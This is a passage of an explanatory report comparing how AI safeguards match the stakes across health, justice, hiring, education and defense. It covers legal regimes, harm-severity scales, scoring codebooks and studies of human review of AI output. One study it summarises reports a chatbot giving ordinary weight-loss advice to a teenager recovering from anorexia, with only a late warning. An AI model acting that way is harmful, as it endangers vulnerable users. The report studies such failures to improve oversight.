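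US medical device law makes a distinction much like the memo's. Since 2016 it has exempted some software that advises doctors, provided they can review the reasons for its advice and don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify. All of these exemptions give organizations an incentive to describe their AI as advisory.

### The five sectors side by side

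The next table compares typical uses in each sector: diagnostic devices, software that informs police or court decisions, applicant ranking, exam grading and autonomous weapons. It leaves out general laws on liability, discrimination and due process, which apply with or without AI. Article numbers refer to the AI Act, whose main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

| Sector | Testing | Review | Redress | Monitoring |
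|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | EU: Articles 9–15. US: FDA evidence rules, by class | EU: outside assessor under device law. US: FDA review of most class II and all class III devices | EU: complaint to a regulator (Article 85). US: no AI-specific right in FDA rules | EU: device law, Article 72. US: FDA reporting rules |
| Justice | EU: Articles 9–15. US: M-25-21, federal agencies only | EU: maker's own assessment, except some biometrics (Article 43); human oversight (Article 14). US: reviewer inside the agency (M-25-21) | EU: right to an explanation (Article 86). US: human review and appeal (M-25-21) | EU: Articles 72 and 73. US: M-25-21 |
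| Hiring | EU: Articles 9–15. US: M-25-21, federal jobs only | EU: maker's own assessment (Article 43); human oversight (Article 14). US: M-25-21; New York City requires outside bias audits | EU: Article 86. US: M-25-21 | EU: Articles 72 and 73. US: M-25-21 |
| Education | EU: Articles 9–15. US: M-25-21, federal agencies only | EU: maker's own assessment (Article 43); human oversight (Article 14). US: M-25-21 | EU: Article 86. US: M-25-21 | EU: Articles 72 and 73. US: M-25-21 |
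| Defense | EU: excluded (Article 2(3)). US: Directive 3000.09 | EU: excluded. US: senior officials review some weapons (Directive 3000.09) | EU: excluded. US: none in Directive 3000.09 | EU: excluded. US: retesting after changes (Directive 3000.09) |

Within each system, more serious risk categories generally carry stronger requirements, though the categories are broad. Across sectors, higher stakes don't reliably bring more independent review. A wrongful prison sentence is surely worse than many of the harms a "low to medium risk" medical device could cause, yet EU law requires an outside assessor for the device but not for most court software. This doesn't prove a mismatch, since defendants can usually appeal and patients may have no comparable way to challenge a scan.

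Health doesn't have the strongest safeguards of every type either. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers decisions based on most Annex III systems, but not those based on medical devices. A rejected job applicant will be able to ask what role the software played, while a patient whose scan was misread by software will have no such right under the Act. Whether health or hiring has stronger protection overall therefore depends on how much weight we give to review before use and to redress afterwards.

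In the United States, protection often depends on who uses the software. A federal agency that ranks job applicants by AI score must follow all seven minimum practices, but a private company using the same software has no equivalent nationwide duty, even though being turned down may hurt the applicant just as much.

The EU, OMB and FDA categories also take little account of exposure. Under the AI Act, software that ranks 100 million job applicants will have the same basic duties as software that ranks 1,000. The omnibus gives the EU's AI Office control over AI in very large online platforms, partly because of their reach, but it doesn't change which tests those systems need.

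## How can the severity of very different harms be compared?

To judge whether court software needs stricter checks than medical software, one has to compare harms as different as a wrongful arrest and a missed cancer. Five invented cases, one from each sector, show the difficulty:

- **Missed cancer:** software clears a scan, and the patient dies of a cancer that doctors could have treated.
- **Wrongful arrest:** face recognition picks out the wrong person, who spends a month in jail.
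- **Rejected job application:** ranking software gives a qualified older applicant a low score.
- **False accusation of cheating:** exam software flags an honest student, who fails the course.
- **Strike on civilians:** targeting software mistakes a home for a military site, and the attack kills 20 people.

### The MIT severity scale

The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a severity scale that covers all five fields. A language model reads reports from the public AI Incident Database and rates how severe each type of harm was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories. Ten build on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

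Each category has five levels. These are shortened definitions for four of the original ten categories, from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind a related expert survey:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Limited restrictions at most |
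| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Severe restrictions on thousands of people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalized discrimination | Major violations affecting thousands |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression | Systematic violations affecting up to millions |
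| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Oppression on a global scale | Complete loss of rights |

If a case involves several types of harm, the survey's instructions were to use the highest level. Under the original ten categories, the five cases would score roughly as follows:

| Case | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 3 | One death |
| Wrongful arrest | 2 | Lost income above $10,000 |
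| Rejected job application | 1 or 2 | 2 if the discrimination is clear |
| False accusation of cheating | 1 | Small loss to one student |
| Strike on civilians | 3 | 20 deaths |

The missed cancer and the strike get the same level, although the strike kills 20 times as many people. Jailing one innocent person counts as negligible in the rights category because level 2 requires thousands of victims. The arrest reaches level 2 only because of the financial loss. Dobbie and Yang (2021) estimate in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* that people lose almost $30,000 in earnings and benefits when they are in jail awaiting trial. The arrest of someone with no income to lose might stay at level 1.

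An older CSET scale, which the AI Incident Database still displays, would probably rate the arrest "moderate," the third of five levels, because it materially affects someone's civil liberties. Whether justice looks like a high-stakes sector can therefore depend on the scale.

### Do raters agree?

Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in ten categories for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a level conventionally called "fair." The two then agreed on final ratings, and several language models matched those at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. A model may therefore be about as reliable as a person at this task, but that is a low standard, and ten incidents is a small sample. The 0.31 may also understate how well the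 reviewers agreed, because most incidents are negligible in most categories and the measure gives little credit for agreement on common ratings.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), an earlier comparison of the tracker's ratings with human ones, estimated that the severity ratings differed by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. Ratings of discrimination are therefore probably less reliable than ratings of deaths, which makes hiring and education harder to score than health.

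People seem to find severity harder to judge than the kind of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) is a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Human coders' agreement was 0.73 on the type of harm but 0.58 on which incidents to flag as worst cases, though the two figures come from different statistics.

### Why the levels can't be averaged

The five levels are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring the distances between them. Anyone who averages the levels assumes that those distances are equal. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of raters who agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience. The same raters would probably disagree about whether the two gaps are equally large.

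Suppose system A causes two incidents at level 3, while system B causes one at level 1 and one at level 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so A looks worse. But the numbers only show the order of the levels, and 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would show the same order. With those numbers, A averages 100 and B averages 500.5, so B looks worse. For physical harm, the second scale is arguably more realistic, since level 3 stops at 99 casualties and level 4 goes up to a million deaths.

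A safer method is to compare the share of incidents at or above each level. If one system has the larger share at every level, it is worse no matter how far apart the levels are. Here, A has a larger share of incidents at level 2 or above, but B has a larger share at level 4 or above, so ranking them requires knowing how far apart the levels are.

### Lorenz zonoids

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, compare whole distributions of harm without treating the levels as quantities. They start from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show what share of all income goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20% and so on. The Gini index summarizes the curve in one number, which is higher when incomes are more unequal.

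The study covers 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Each has three ratings per category: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that the model inferred from the description. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve so that it can handle all three at once:

1. For one category, such as privacy, count the incidents at each of the five levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm.
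2. Take every possible group of levels, such as level 2 alone or levels 1 and 4 together. There are 2⁵ = 32 groups, including the empty one.
3. For each group, calculate its share of the five levels and its share of the direct, indirect and inferred ratings. Levels 1 and 4 are 40% of the levels but might contain 85% of the direct ratings.
4. Plot these shares as points and find the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. This is the zonoid.

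Giudici and colleagues then calculate two versions of the Gini index for several dimensions. Both are higher when incidents are concentrated in fewer levels. Environmental harm ranks first on both, followed by infrastructure damage, property damage, physical harm and harm to democracy. Malicious content ranks last.

This ranking is a poor guide to severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Environmental harm tops the list because nearly all of its ratings are the same. It scores 0.461 on one of the two indices, the relative distance-Gini. Under the formula, a category would score 0.462 whether every rating were "negligible" or every rating were "catastrophic." Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, but still suggest that the top categories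 may deserve closer examination, which the index alone does not justify.

They also calculated a simpler score from *AI Harmonics*, which does use the order of the levels. For direct harm, it put malicious content first and environmental harm last. Vei and colleagues designed this score to avoid assumptions about distance, but the assumption returns in the algebra. The score is the area under a curve that plots the levels against the cumulative share of incidents. With the tracker's ratings, which run from 0 to 5, and straight lines between the points,

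score = (average rating + 0.5) / 6.

The score therefore ranks categories in the same order as their average ratings. Malicious content's score of 0.359 corresponds to an average rating of about 1.65, and environmental harm's score of 0.250 to an average of 1.

### Years of life, money and jail time

Even a perfect ranking could not tell us how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one missed cancer. That requires a common unit.

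Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. *Years of life lost in patients with a false-negative diagnosis* followed 9,063 German patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors had initially missed the cancer in 206 of them, who lost an average of 8.2 years of life compared with the others. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the cancers doctors miss and those they catch, rather than to late treatment. If the 20 people killed in the strike would each have lived another 40 years, the strike took 800 years of life, nearly 100 times as many as a typical missed melanoma, yet the MIT scale puts both at level 3.

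The main objection to QALYs is that a year lived with a disability counts for less, so saving a disabled person's life appears to be worth less. Analysts can avoid this by counting every year of life equally, but then they give no weight to pain or disability that doesn't shorten life. Neither version captures what is wrong with jailing an innocent person who stays healthy.

Money can measure more kinds of harm. *The National Health Service urgent cancer referral pathway for suspected urological cancers*, an economic study of a cancer test, values each QALY at £20,000, a threshold UK health authorities use. At that rate, 8.2 years in full health are worth £164,000 before discounting. For the arrest, one could use Dobbie and Yang's $30,000. But lost earnings make it look worse to jail a banker than a cleaner, and a dollar means more to someone who has few of them, as The Appeal's *Virtually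 no one is dangerous enough to justify jail* points out. Governments can instead use one value for everyone, as the cancer study does for a year of healthy life. They would still have to decide what a month of liberty is worth, and they couldn't base that value on earnings.

Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, had people compare harms directly rather than in money. They asked how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a given crime. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery, and a month for an aggravated assault. By that standard, the wrongful arrest belongs with serious violence, well above its place on the MIT scale.

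Respondents who had been in jail, or who had been victims of crime, gave similar answers to those who hadn't, which eases the concern that people may be bad at imagining jail. Stevenson and Mayson also found little difference between men and women. But a similar survey by the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, according to Inquest. Researchers could ask the same kind of question about the other cases, such as how many days in jail would be as bad as failing a course over a false accusation.

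### Asking experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds. After each round, the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 points among the five MIT levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organizations added no new AI-specific safeguards.

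Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. Risks with the same average severity can still differ in their estimated chance of catastrophe, which was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition, although the margins of error overlap.

The main objection, which Saeri and colleagues raise themselves, is that the same level may not be equally bad in every category. For example, they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million that marks level 5. The money thresholds are also inconsistent. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, while level 5 starts at one million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues reply that they needed some scale to cover such different harms and used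 the best one they could find. That is fair for a first ranking of broad risks, but it doesn't make the levels interchangeable, and Mylius, who built the tracker's classification tool, does not claim that they are. Yet the instruction to use the highest level across categories only makes sense if the levels are at least roughly equivalent.

The survey also can't be used to rank the five sectors by stakes. Its main scenario keeps existing safeguards in place, so the estimates partly reflect the protection people already have. The experts named national security as one of the most vulnerable sectors, but they were judging how much AI could harm the sector, not how much military AI could harm civilians.

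### One grave harm or many smaller ones

Suppose face recognition leads to 200 wrongful detentions a year, each costing the victim $30,000, and hiring software wrongly rejects 100,000 applications. Each rejected applicant would have had a 5% chance of a job worth $10,000 more to them than their next best option, so the average loss is $500. Apart from the $30,000, these numbers are invented.

| | Wrongful detention | Wrongful rejection |
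|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 200 | 100,000 |
| Average loss per person | $30,000 | $500 |
| Total loss | $6 million | $50 million |

The harm to each person is 60 times as severe in justice as in hiring, but the total harm is about eight times as large in hiring.

The detention total leaves out the loss of liberty itself. If that loss is valued at more than $220,000 per person, justice has the larger total too. The hiring total may be too high, because someone else usually gets the job. If that person gains as much as the rejected applicant loses, most of the harm is unfairness, which the total doesn't measure.

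Some philosophers reject such sums. They argue that nobody should have to spend a month in jail to spare others small losses, however many people that would help. Defenders of adding reply that societies routinely accept a few grave harms for small benefits to many people, for example by letting cars drive faster than walking pace. An intermediate view is that smaller harms count only if they are serious enough to be comparable with the grave one. About 5,000 of the 100,000 applicants would have gotten the job, and losing $10,000 isn't trivial, even if a 5% chance of a job may seem trivial next to a month in jail.

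Data can't determine how to weigh very different harms against each other, so a study should report severity per person and total harm separately. The MIT levels make that difficult because they already rise with the number of victims, and multiplying them by exposure would count the victims twice.

### Lasting and accumulated harms

Reversibility can also change how the cases rank. Nobody can reverse the deaths from the missed cancer or the strike. A court can release the wrongly arrested person but can't give back the month in detention, and Dobbie and Yang note that detention can also lead to lost housing and separated families. An employer can reconsider an application until it fills the job, and a school can correct a grade. Of the ten categories that MIT gave its experts, only environmental damage mentions reversibility, so a study would have to score reversibility separately, as Canada's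 questionnaire does.

Whether a harm can be reversed depends partly on the redress available. A false accusation of cheating may be easy to undo at a school with a good appeals process but permanent at one without. When judging the stakes, a study should therefore count an appeals process that covers all exam results, but not one that the school created because of the software.

Harm can also build up over many events, as in the repeated rejections that Derek Mobley alleges. If exam software wrongly flags 1% of honest students in each exam and the errors are independent, an honest student has about a 26% chance of at least one false accusation over 30 exams. If the software instead kept wrongly flagging the same students, such as those whose disability affects how they move, fewer students would face accusations, but some would face them repeatedly. Each accusation might be level 1, but the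 pattern could amount to systemic discrimination, which is level 2 or higher.

The MIT tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up in this way. When harms are too widespread or too private for incident reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. For the exam software, that would mean following students across all their exams and comparing how often the software wrongly flags different groups.

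## How can the strength of safeguards be scored and set against the stakes?

Measuring the stakes is half of the comparison. The other half is a score for the safeguards, and two raters will only arrive at similar scores if they look for the same evidence. A codebook for the four types of safeguard could look like this:

| Type | Required | Reported | Performed | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
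| Testing | A rule demands tests before use | The maker says it tests | Dated results, including results for different groups | Tests found faults, and fixing them reduced errors |
| Review | A rule demands an outside assessor, or a person able to overrule the software | The organization names its assessor or reviewers | Records of what they examined, how long they took and what they changed | Reviewers correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone |
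| Redress | A legal right to appeal | A stated appeal route | Appeals filed and decided | Wrong decisions overturned and the harm repaired |
| Monitoring | A rule demands tracking or incident reports | A monitoring plan | Regular figures on errors and harm | Problems came to light, and the response reduced harm |

Raters should score each level separately. To get from evidence to a number, they could answer five questions about each type and give two points for "yes," one for "partly" and none for "no." For redress at the performed level, the questions might be:

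1. Did the organization tell people that AI contributed to the decision?
2. Did it tell them how to appeal?
3. Did it decide the appeals it received?
4. Did someone new to the case decide them?
5. Did the answers come in time to matter?

An employer would score 5 out of 10 if it told applicants about the AI and how to appeal, but decided only half of the appeals, had the original recruiter decide them, and answered after filling the job.

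Effectiveness is harder to score because the obvious figures are ambiguous. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 200 of those claimants appeal and 150 win. The agency has corrected only 15% of its mistakes, even though 75% of appeals succeeded. A small number of appeals could mean that the agency makes few mistakes or that few people know they can appeal. Researchers would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals to find out which.

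Who did the checking also matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organization they audit, and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, whom the organization does not hire. New York City's bias audits of hiring software are external in this sense, so the auditor works for a company with an interest in the result. A codebook could reserve full marks for audits by people the audited organization doesn't pay.

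### Do human reviewers catch AI mistakes?

The EU's AI Act and the US memo on federal agencies both rely on people to oversee high-risk systems. A rater working from documents would give credit for this oversight, but human reviewers often follow AI advice they should reject.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some used an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. Others used one that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and were told that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either system. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode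 it to suit their own preferences. The researchers paid participants according to how their chosen applicants performed, which may have given them a reason to follow a biased system that seemed accurate, but real employers have the same incentive. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these figures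 don't measure how often radiologists are misled in practice. Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct ones.

Watching what reviewers do is much more informative than asking whether they trust the software. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

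Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues asked 66 law students to check debt collection cases that the plaintiff could win because the defendant had not responded. Students with an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than those without it. They caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that staff who used an algorithm produced smaller racial and other disparities in investigations than the algorithm alone would have.

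The conditions of review probably explain some of these differences. The law students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas attorneys at the Los Angeles court that handles such cases have about four. Worledge and colleagues also examined 92 real requests for judgment and found six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds they checked. The court's review involved no AI, but it was a required safeguard that was carried out and still caught none of these defects.

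A safeguard's strength can also depend on whether people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) randomly assigned trainee teachers to judge a classroom problem before or after seeing AI advice. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high among those who judged first. When the advice was good, those who judged first did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant and the sample was too small to rule out a real disadvantage.

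What reviewers see also affects their accuracy, so a codebook that records only whether a human reviews the output would miss important differences between safeguards. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. Showing them only the evidence it had found made them more accurate when the AI was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, in which a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points.

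### Measuring review by its results

A high catch rate isn't enough, because reviewers can also spoil correct outputs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests counting four outcomes: errors corrected, errors accepted, correct outputs needlessly changed, and unclear cases passed on to someone else. Here is an invented example with 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong:

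| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides often | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Overrides rarely | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The second reviewer catches 80% of the errors and still leaves more of them than there were at the start.

The catch rate also depends on the software. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, some of which were different people whom commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. People accepted 8.5% of these false matches at the software's loosest setting and 21% at its strictest, where the only false matches left were between people who look very much alike. But the software makes about 100 times fewer false matches at the strictest setting, so if those rates held generally, about 40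 times fewer would get past both the software and the reviewer. Scoring only the catch rate would therefore rank the safer setting lower.

The same people recognized only 67% of the true matches, counting "not sure" as a failure. They also didn't see the software's result. In police work they usually would, and might go along with it more often. Four algorithms with similar accuracy produced false matches that were not equally hard to spot, and reviewers' error rate was nearly twice as high with one algorithm as with another. An agency therefore can't assume that its reviewers will do as well with a new product as with the old one.

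Organizations usually don't know which outputs are wrong, so catch rates are hard to calculate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the reviewer's work and recording how many the reviewer finds. It also recommends comparing how often people override the software with how often the software is wrong. If the software is wrong 5% of the time and nobody has ever overridden it, the review isn't working.

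Reviewers also can't correct errors they never see, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues about AI in public services. If an agency's staff review only the software's low-confidence outputs, and those contain 30% of the errors, even perfect reviewers would miss the other 70%.

### Turning the codebook into an index

An index combines the four scores into one number. The scores and stakes ranks below are invented. The scores describe one system per sector at the performed level.

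| System | Stakes rank | Testing | Review | Redress | Monitoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense: targeting | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5.75 |
| Health: scan reading | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Justice: face recognition | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5.50 |
| Hiring: applicant ranking | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Education: exam monitoring | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3.75 |

Health looks best guarded if every type of safeguard counts equally. If redress counts for 40% and the other three types for 20% each, justice comes first with 6.0, ahead of health with 5.4 and defense with 4.8. Justice leads whenever redress counts for more than about 32% and the other three types share the rest equally.

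Equal weights count a point for redress the same as a point for testing. But redress is worth less when a harm can't be reversed, because an appeal can then do little. Ideally, the weights would reflect how much harm each type of safeguard prevents in each use, but nobody has measured this across the five sectors.

With an average, strong testing can also make up for almost no redress. An alternative is the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four scores, which is pulled down more by a very low score. On this measure, defense drops from 5.75 to 4.4 and falls behind justice, which scores 5.3.

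These are good reasons to publish the four scores next to any index. Readers can then apply their own weights and see which conclusions hold under any weights. In this example, the justice system scores at least as high as the hiring system on every type, so no choice of weights would put hiring ahead. The separate scores also show that the targeting system offers its victims almost no redress, which readers could not tell from its respectable average.

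### Blanks and disagreements

Some information will be missing, especially in defense. Raters should record whether this is because a safeguard doesn't exist, because it doesn't apply or because the organization won't disclose it.

Suppose the military had kept its monitoring secret, leaving that score missing. Omitting the score would give defense an average of 5.3, which assumes that its monitoring is as good as its other safeguards. Counting it as zero would give 4.0, which assumes no monitoring at all. The average could be anywhere from 4.0 to 6.5, which would rank defense anywhere from first to fourth among the five fields. A study should publish that range, because a single number would not show the uncertainty.

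"Not applicable" needs a strict definition. A person killed in a strike can't appeal it, but the military could still investigate the strike and compensate relatives. A military with no such process should therefore score zero, because marking it "not applicable" would raise the average.

At least two people should score each system without seeing each other's answers. The court study is a useful model. Before anyone could judge the AI assistant, trained research assistants had to decide whether each of 188 cases met seven legal requirements. On one of these, the amount of the original debt, they agreed 92% of the time. That sounds excellent, but nearly all cases met the requirement, so two people who answered "yes" almost every time would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

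kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With observed agreement of 92%, the published kappa of 0.50 implies chance agreement of about 84%, since (0.92 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.50. Worledge and colleagues considered this kappa only moderate, so they had a third person judge every case and used the majority answer. High chance agreement could also lower kappa for safeguard scores, for example if almost every organization claims to have a monitoring plan.

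Canada's questionnaire shows that both risk and mitigation can be scored. Cen and Alur counted 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. But departments first fill in the questionnaire before they use the system, so the initial mitigation score mostly reflects planned measures.

### *Safe for Whom?*

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, rated both the danger of chatbot advice and the protection against it. They put health and finance questions, modeled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in each field invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 to 7 on three scales:

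- how likely harm was
- how severe it could be
- how adequate the safeguards were, meaning warnings, referrals to professionals and similar precautions in the answer.

Fixed rules combined the ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards into an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). For example, if likelihood and severity were both at least 5, overall safety should be 1 or 2. A safeguard rating of 5 or more could add a point. The judge rated every answer twice, once without knowing who had asked and once with the user's profile.

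| Chatbot and topic | User unknown | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

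Answers that seemed safe for an unknown user scored about two points lower when the user was highly vulnerable. One such user was a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia who asked how to lose weight. The chatbot gave ordinary diet advice and mentioned eating disorders only at the end. That warning might be enough for most people, but not for a teenager with this history.

In a second experiment, the questions included up to five facts about the user. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, which still left a gap of about a point.

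The size of the original gap is doubtful because the judge's instructions partly created it. They allowed the judge to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability, but only when it was given the profile, so this rule could account for up to half of the two-point drop. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the ratings against human experts' ratings, and experts might not have agreed with each other. When ten professionals ranked which facts about a user matter most for safe advice, their agreement was 0.84 for questions about debt but only 0.15 for questions about drinking and other risky habits, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

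The method would need two changes to check whether safeguards match the stakes. The judge considered the answer's safeguards when rating the likelihood of harm, so they count twice in the overall score. It should instead rate how likely harm would be without them. The overall score also combines danger and protection, so a 4 could mean a mild risk with weak warnings or a serious risk with strong ones. The comparison would have to use the separate ratings.

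The study's scales described each point, often with an example, and the judge had to explain why a score was not one point higher or lower. Both features are worth copying. The study also shows why a codebook should include a separate safeguard score for the most vulnerable people a system affects.

### Comparing the two rankings

Kendall's rank correlation (tau) measures how well the ranking of systems by stakes agrees with their ranking by safeguards. It uses only the order of the systems, so it doesn't require equal gaps between scores.

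Five systems form ten pairs. A pair agrees if the system with higher stakes also has stronger safeguards, and otherwise it is inverted. Then

tau = (agreeing pairs − inverted pairs) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With the simple average, defense and health are the only inverted pair of the ten in the invented data, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

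A match this close could arise by chance. Five systems can be ranked in 120 different orders, all equally likely if safeguards are unrelated to stakes. One order has no inverted pairs, and four have exactly one, because there are four ways to swap two neighbors. The chance of a match at least this good is therefore 5/120, or about 4%. This is the one-sided p-value, and researchers often treat values below 5% as statistically significant.

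| Way of combining the scores | Order of safeguards, strongest first | Inverted pairs | Tau | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Health, defense, justice, hiring, education | 1 | 0.8 | 5/120 = 0.042 |
| Geometric mean | Health, justice, defense, hiring, education | 2 | 0.6 | 14/120 = 0.117 |
| Redress counts 40% | Justice, health, defense, hiring, education | 3 | 0.4 | 29/120 = 0.242 |

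The same scores can be significant evidence that safeguards follow stakes under one index but not under another, and reasonable people disagree about which index to use. Researchers should therefore choose the index before seeing the results and also report those from the alternatives.

Even with a perfect index, five sectors are too few for a reliable significance test. The p-value falls below 5% only if the rankings of safeguards and stakes match perfectly or have a single inverted pair, so one debatable score can decide the result. A high p-value also wouldn't show that safeguards are unrelated to stakes, since a real but imperfect relationship would often produce two or three inverted pairs.

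### Many systems in each sector

With more systems, much weaker relationships become detectable. The larger samples below use a standard approximation that assumes independent systems and no ties:

| Number of systems | Tau needed for one-sided p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | about 0.27 |
| 50 | about 0.16 |
| 200 | about 0.08 |

Systems in the same sector aren't independent, because they share regulators and often vendors. Researchers could account for this by comparing systems only with others in their own sector. These comparisons are also easier to defend, because the harms within a sector are more alike. Forty systems in each of the five sectors would provide 3,900 such pairs. Researchers would then shuffle the safeguard scores within each sector thousands of times to find out how often chance alone would produce the same result.

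However, comparisons within sectors can't replace comparisons between them. Suppose three health systems have stakes of 1, 2 and 3 and safeguard scores of 7, 8 and 9, while three justice systems have stakes of 4, 5 and 6 and safeguard scores of 2, 3 and 4. In all six pairs within a sector, the system with higher stakes has stronger safeguards, so each sector seems to protect people in line with the stakes. But in all nine pairs between the sectors, the justice system has higher stakes and far weaker safeguards, and tau for the six systems together is −0.2.

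A study should therefore report the two kinds of pairs separately. Adding systems makes each sector's position more certain, but with only five sectors, the study can't establish a general rule that sectors with higher stakes have stronger safeguards. It can show whether a particular sector protects people less than another does at similar stakes, if the researchers can defend their scale for comparing the harms.

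Scoring the safeguards would take considerable work. If two raters answered five questions about each type of safeguard for 200 systems, they would have to give 8,000 answers, and those would cover only one level of evidence.

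## What can AI incident databases show, and what do they miss?

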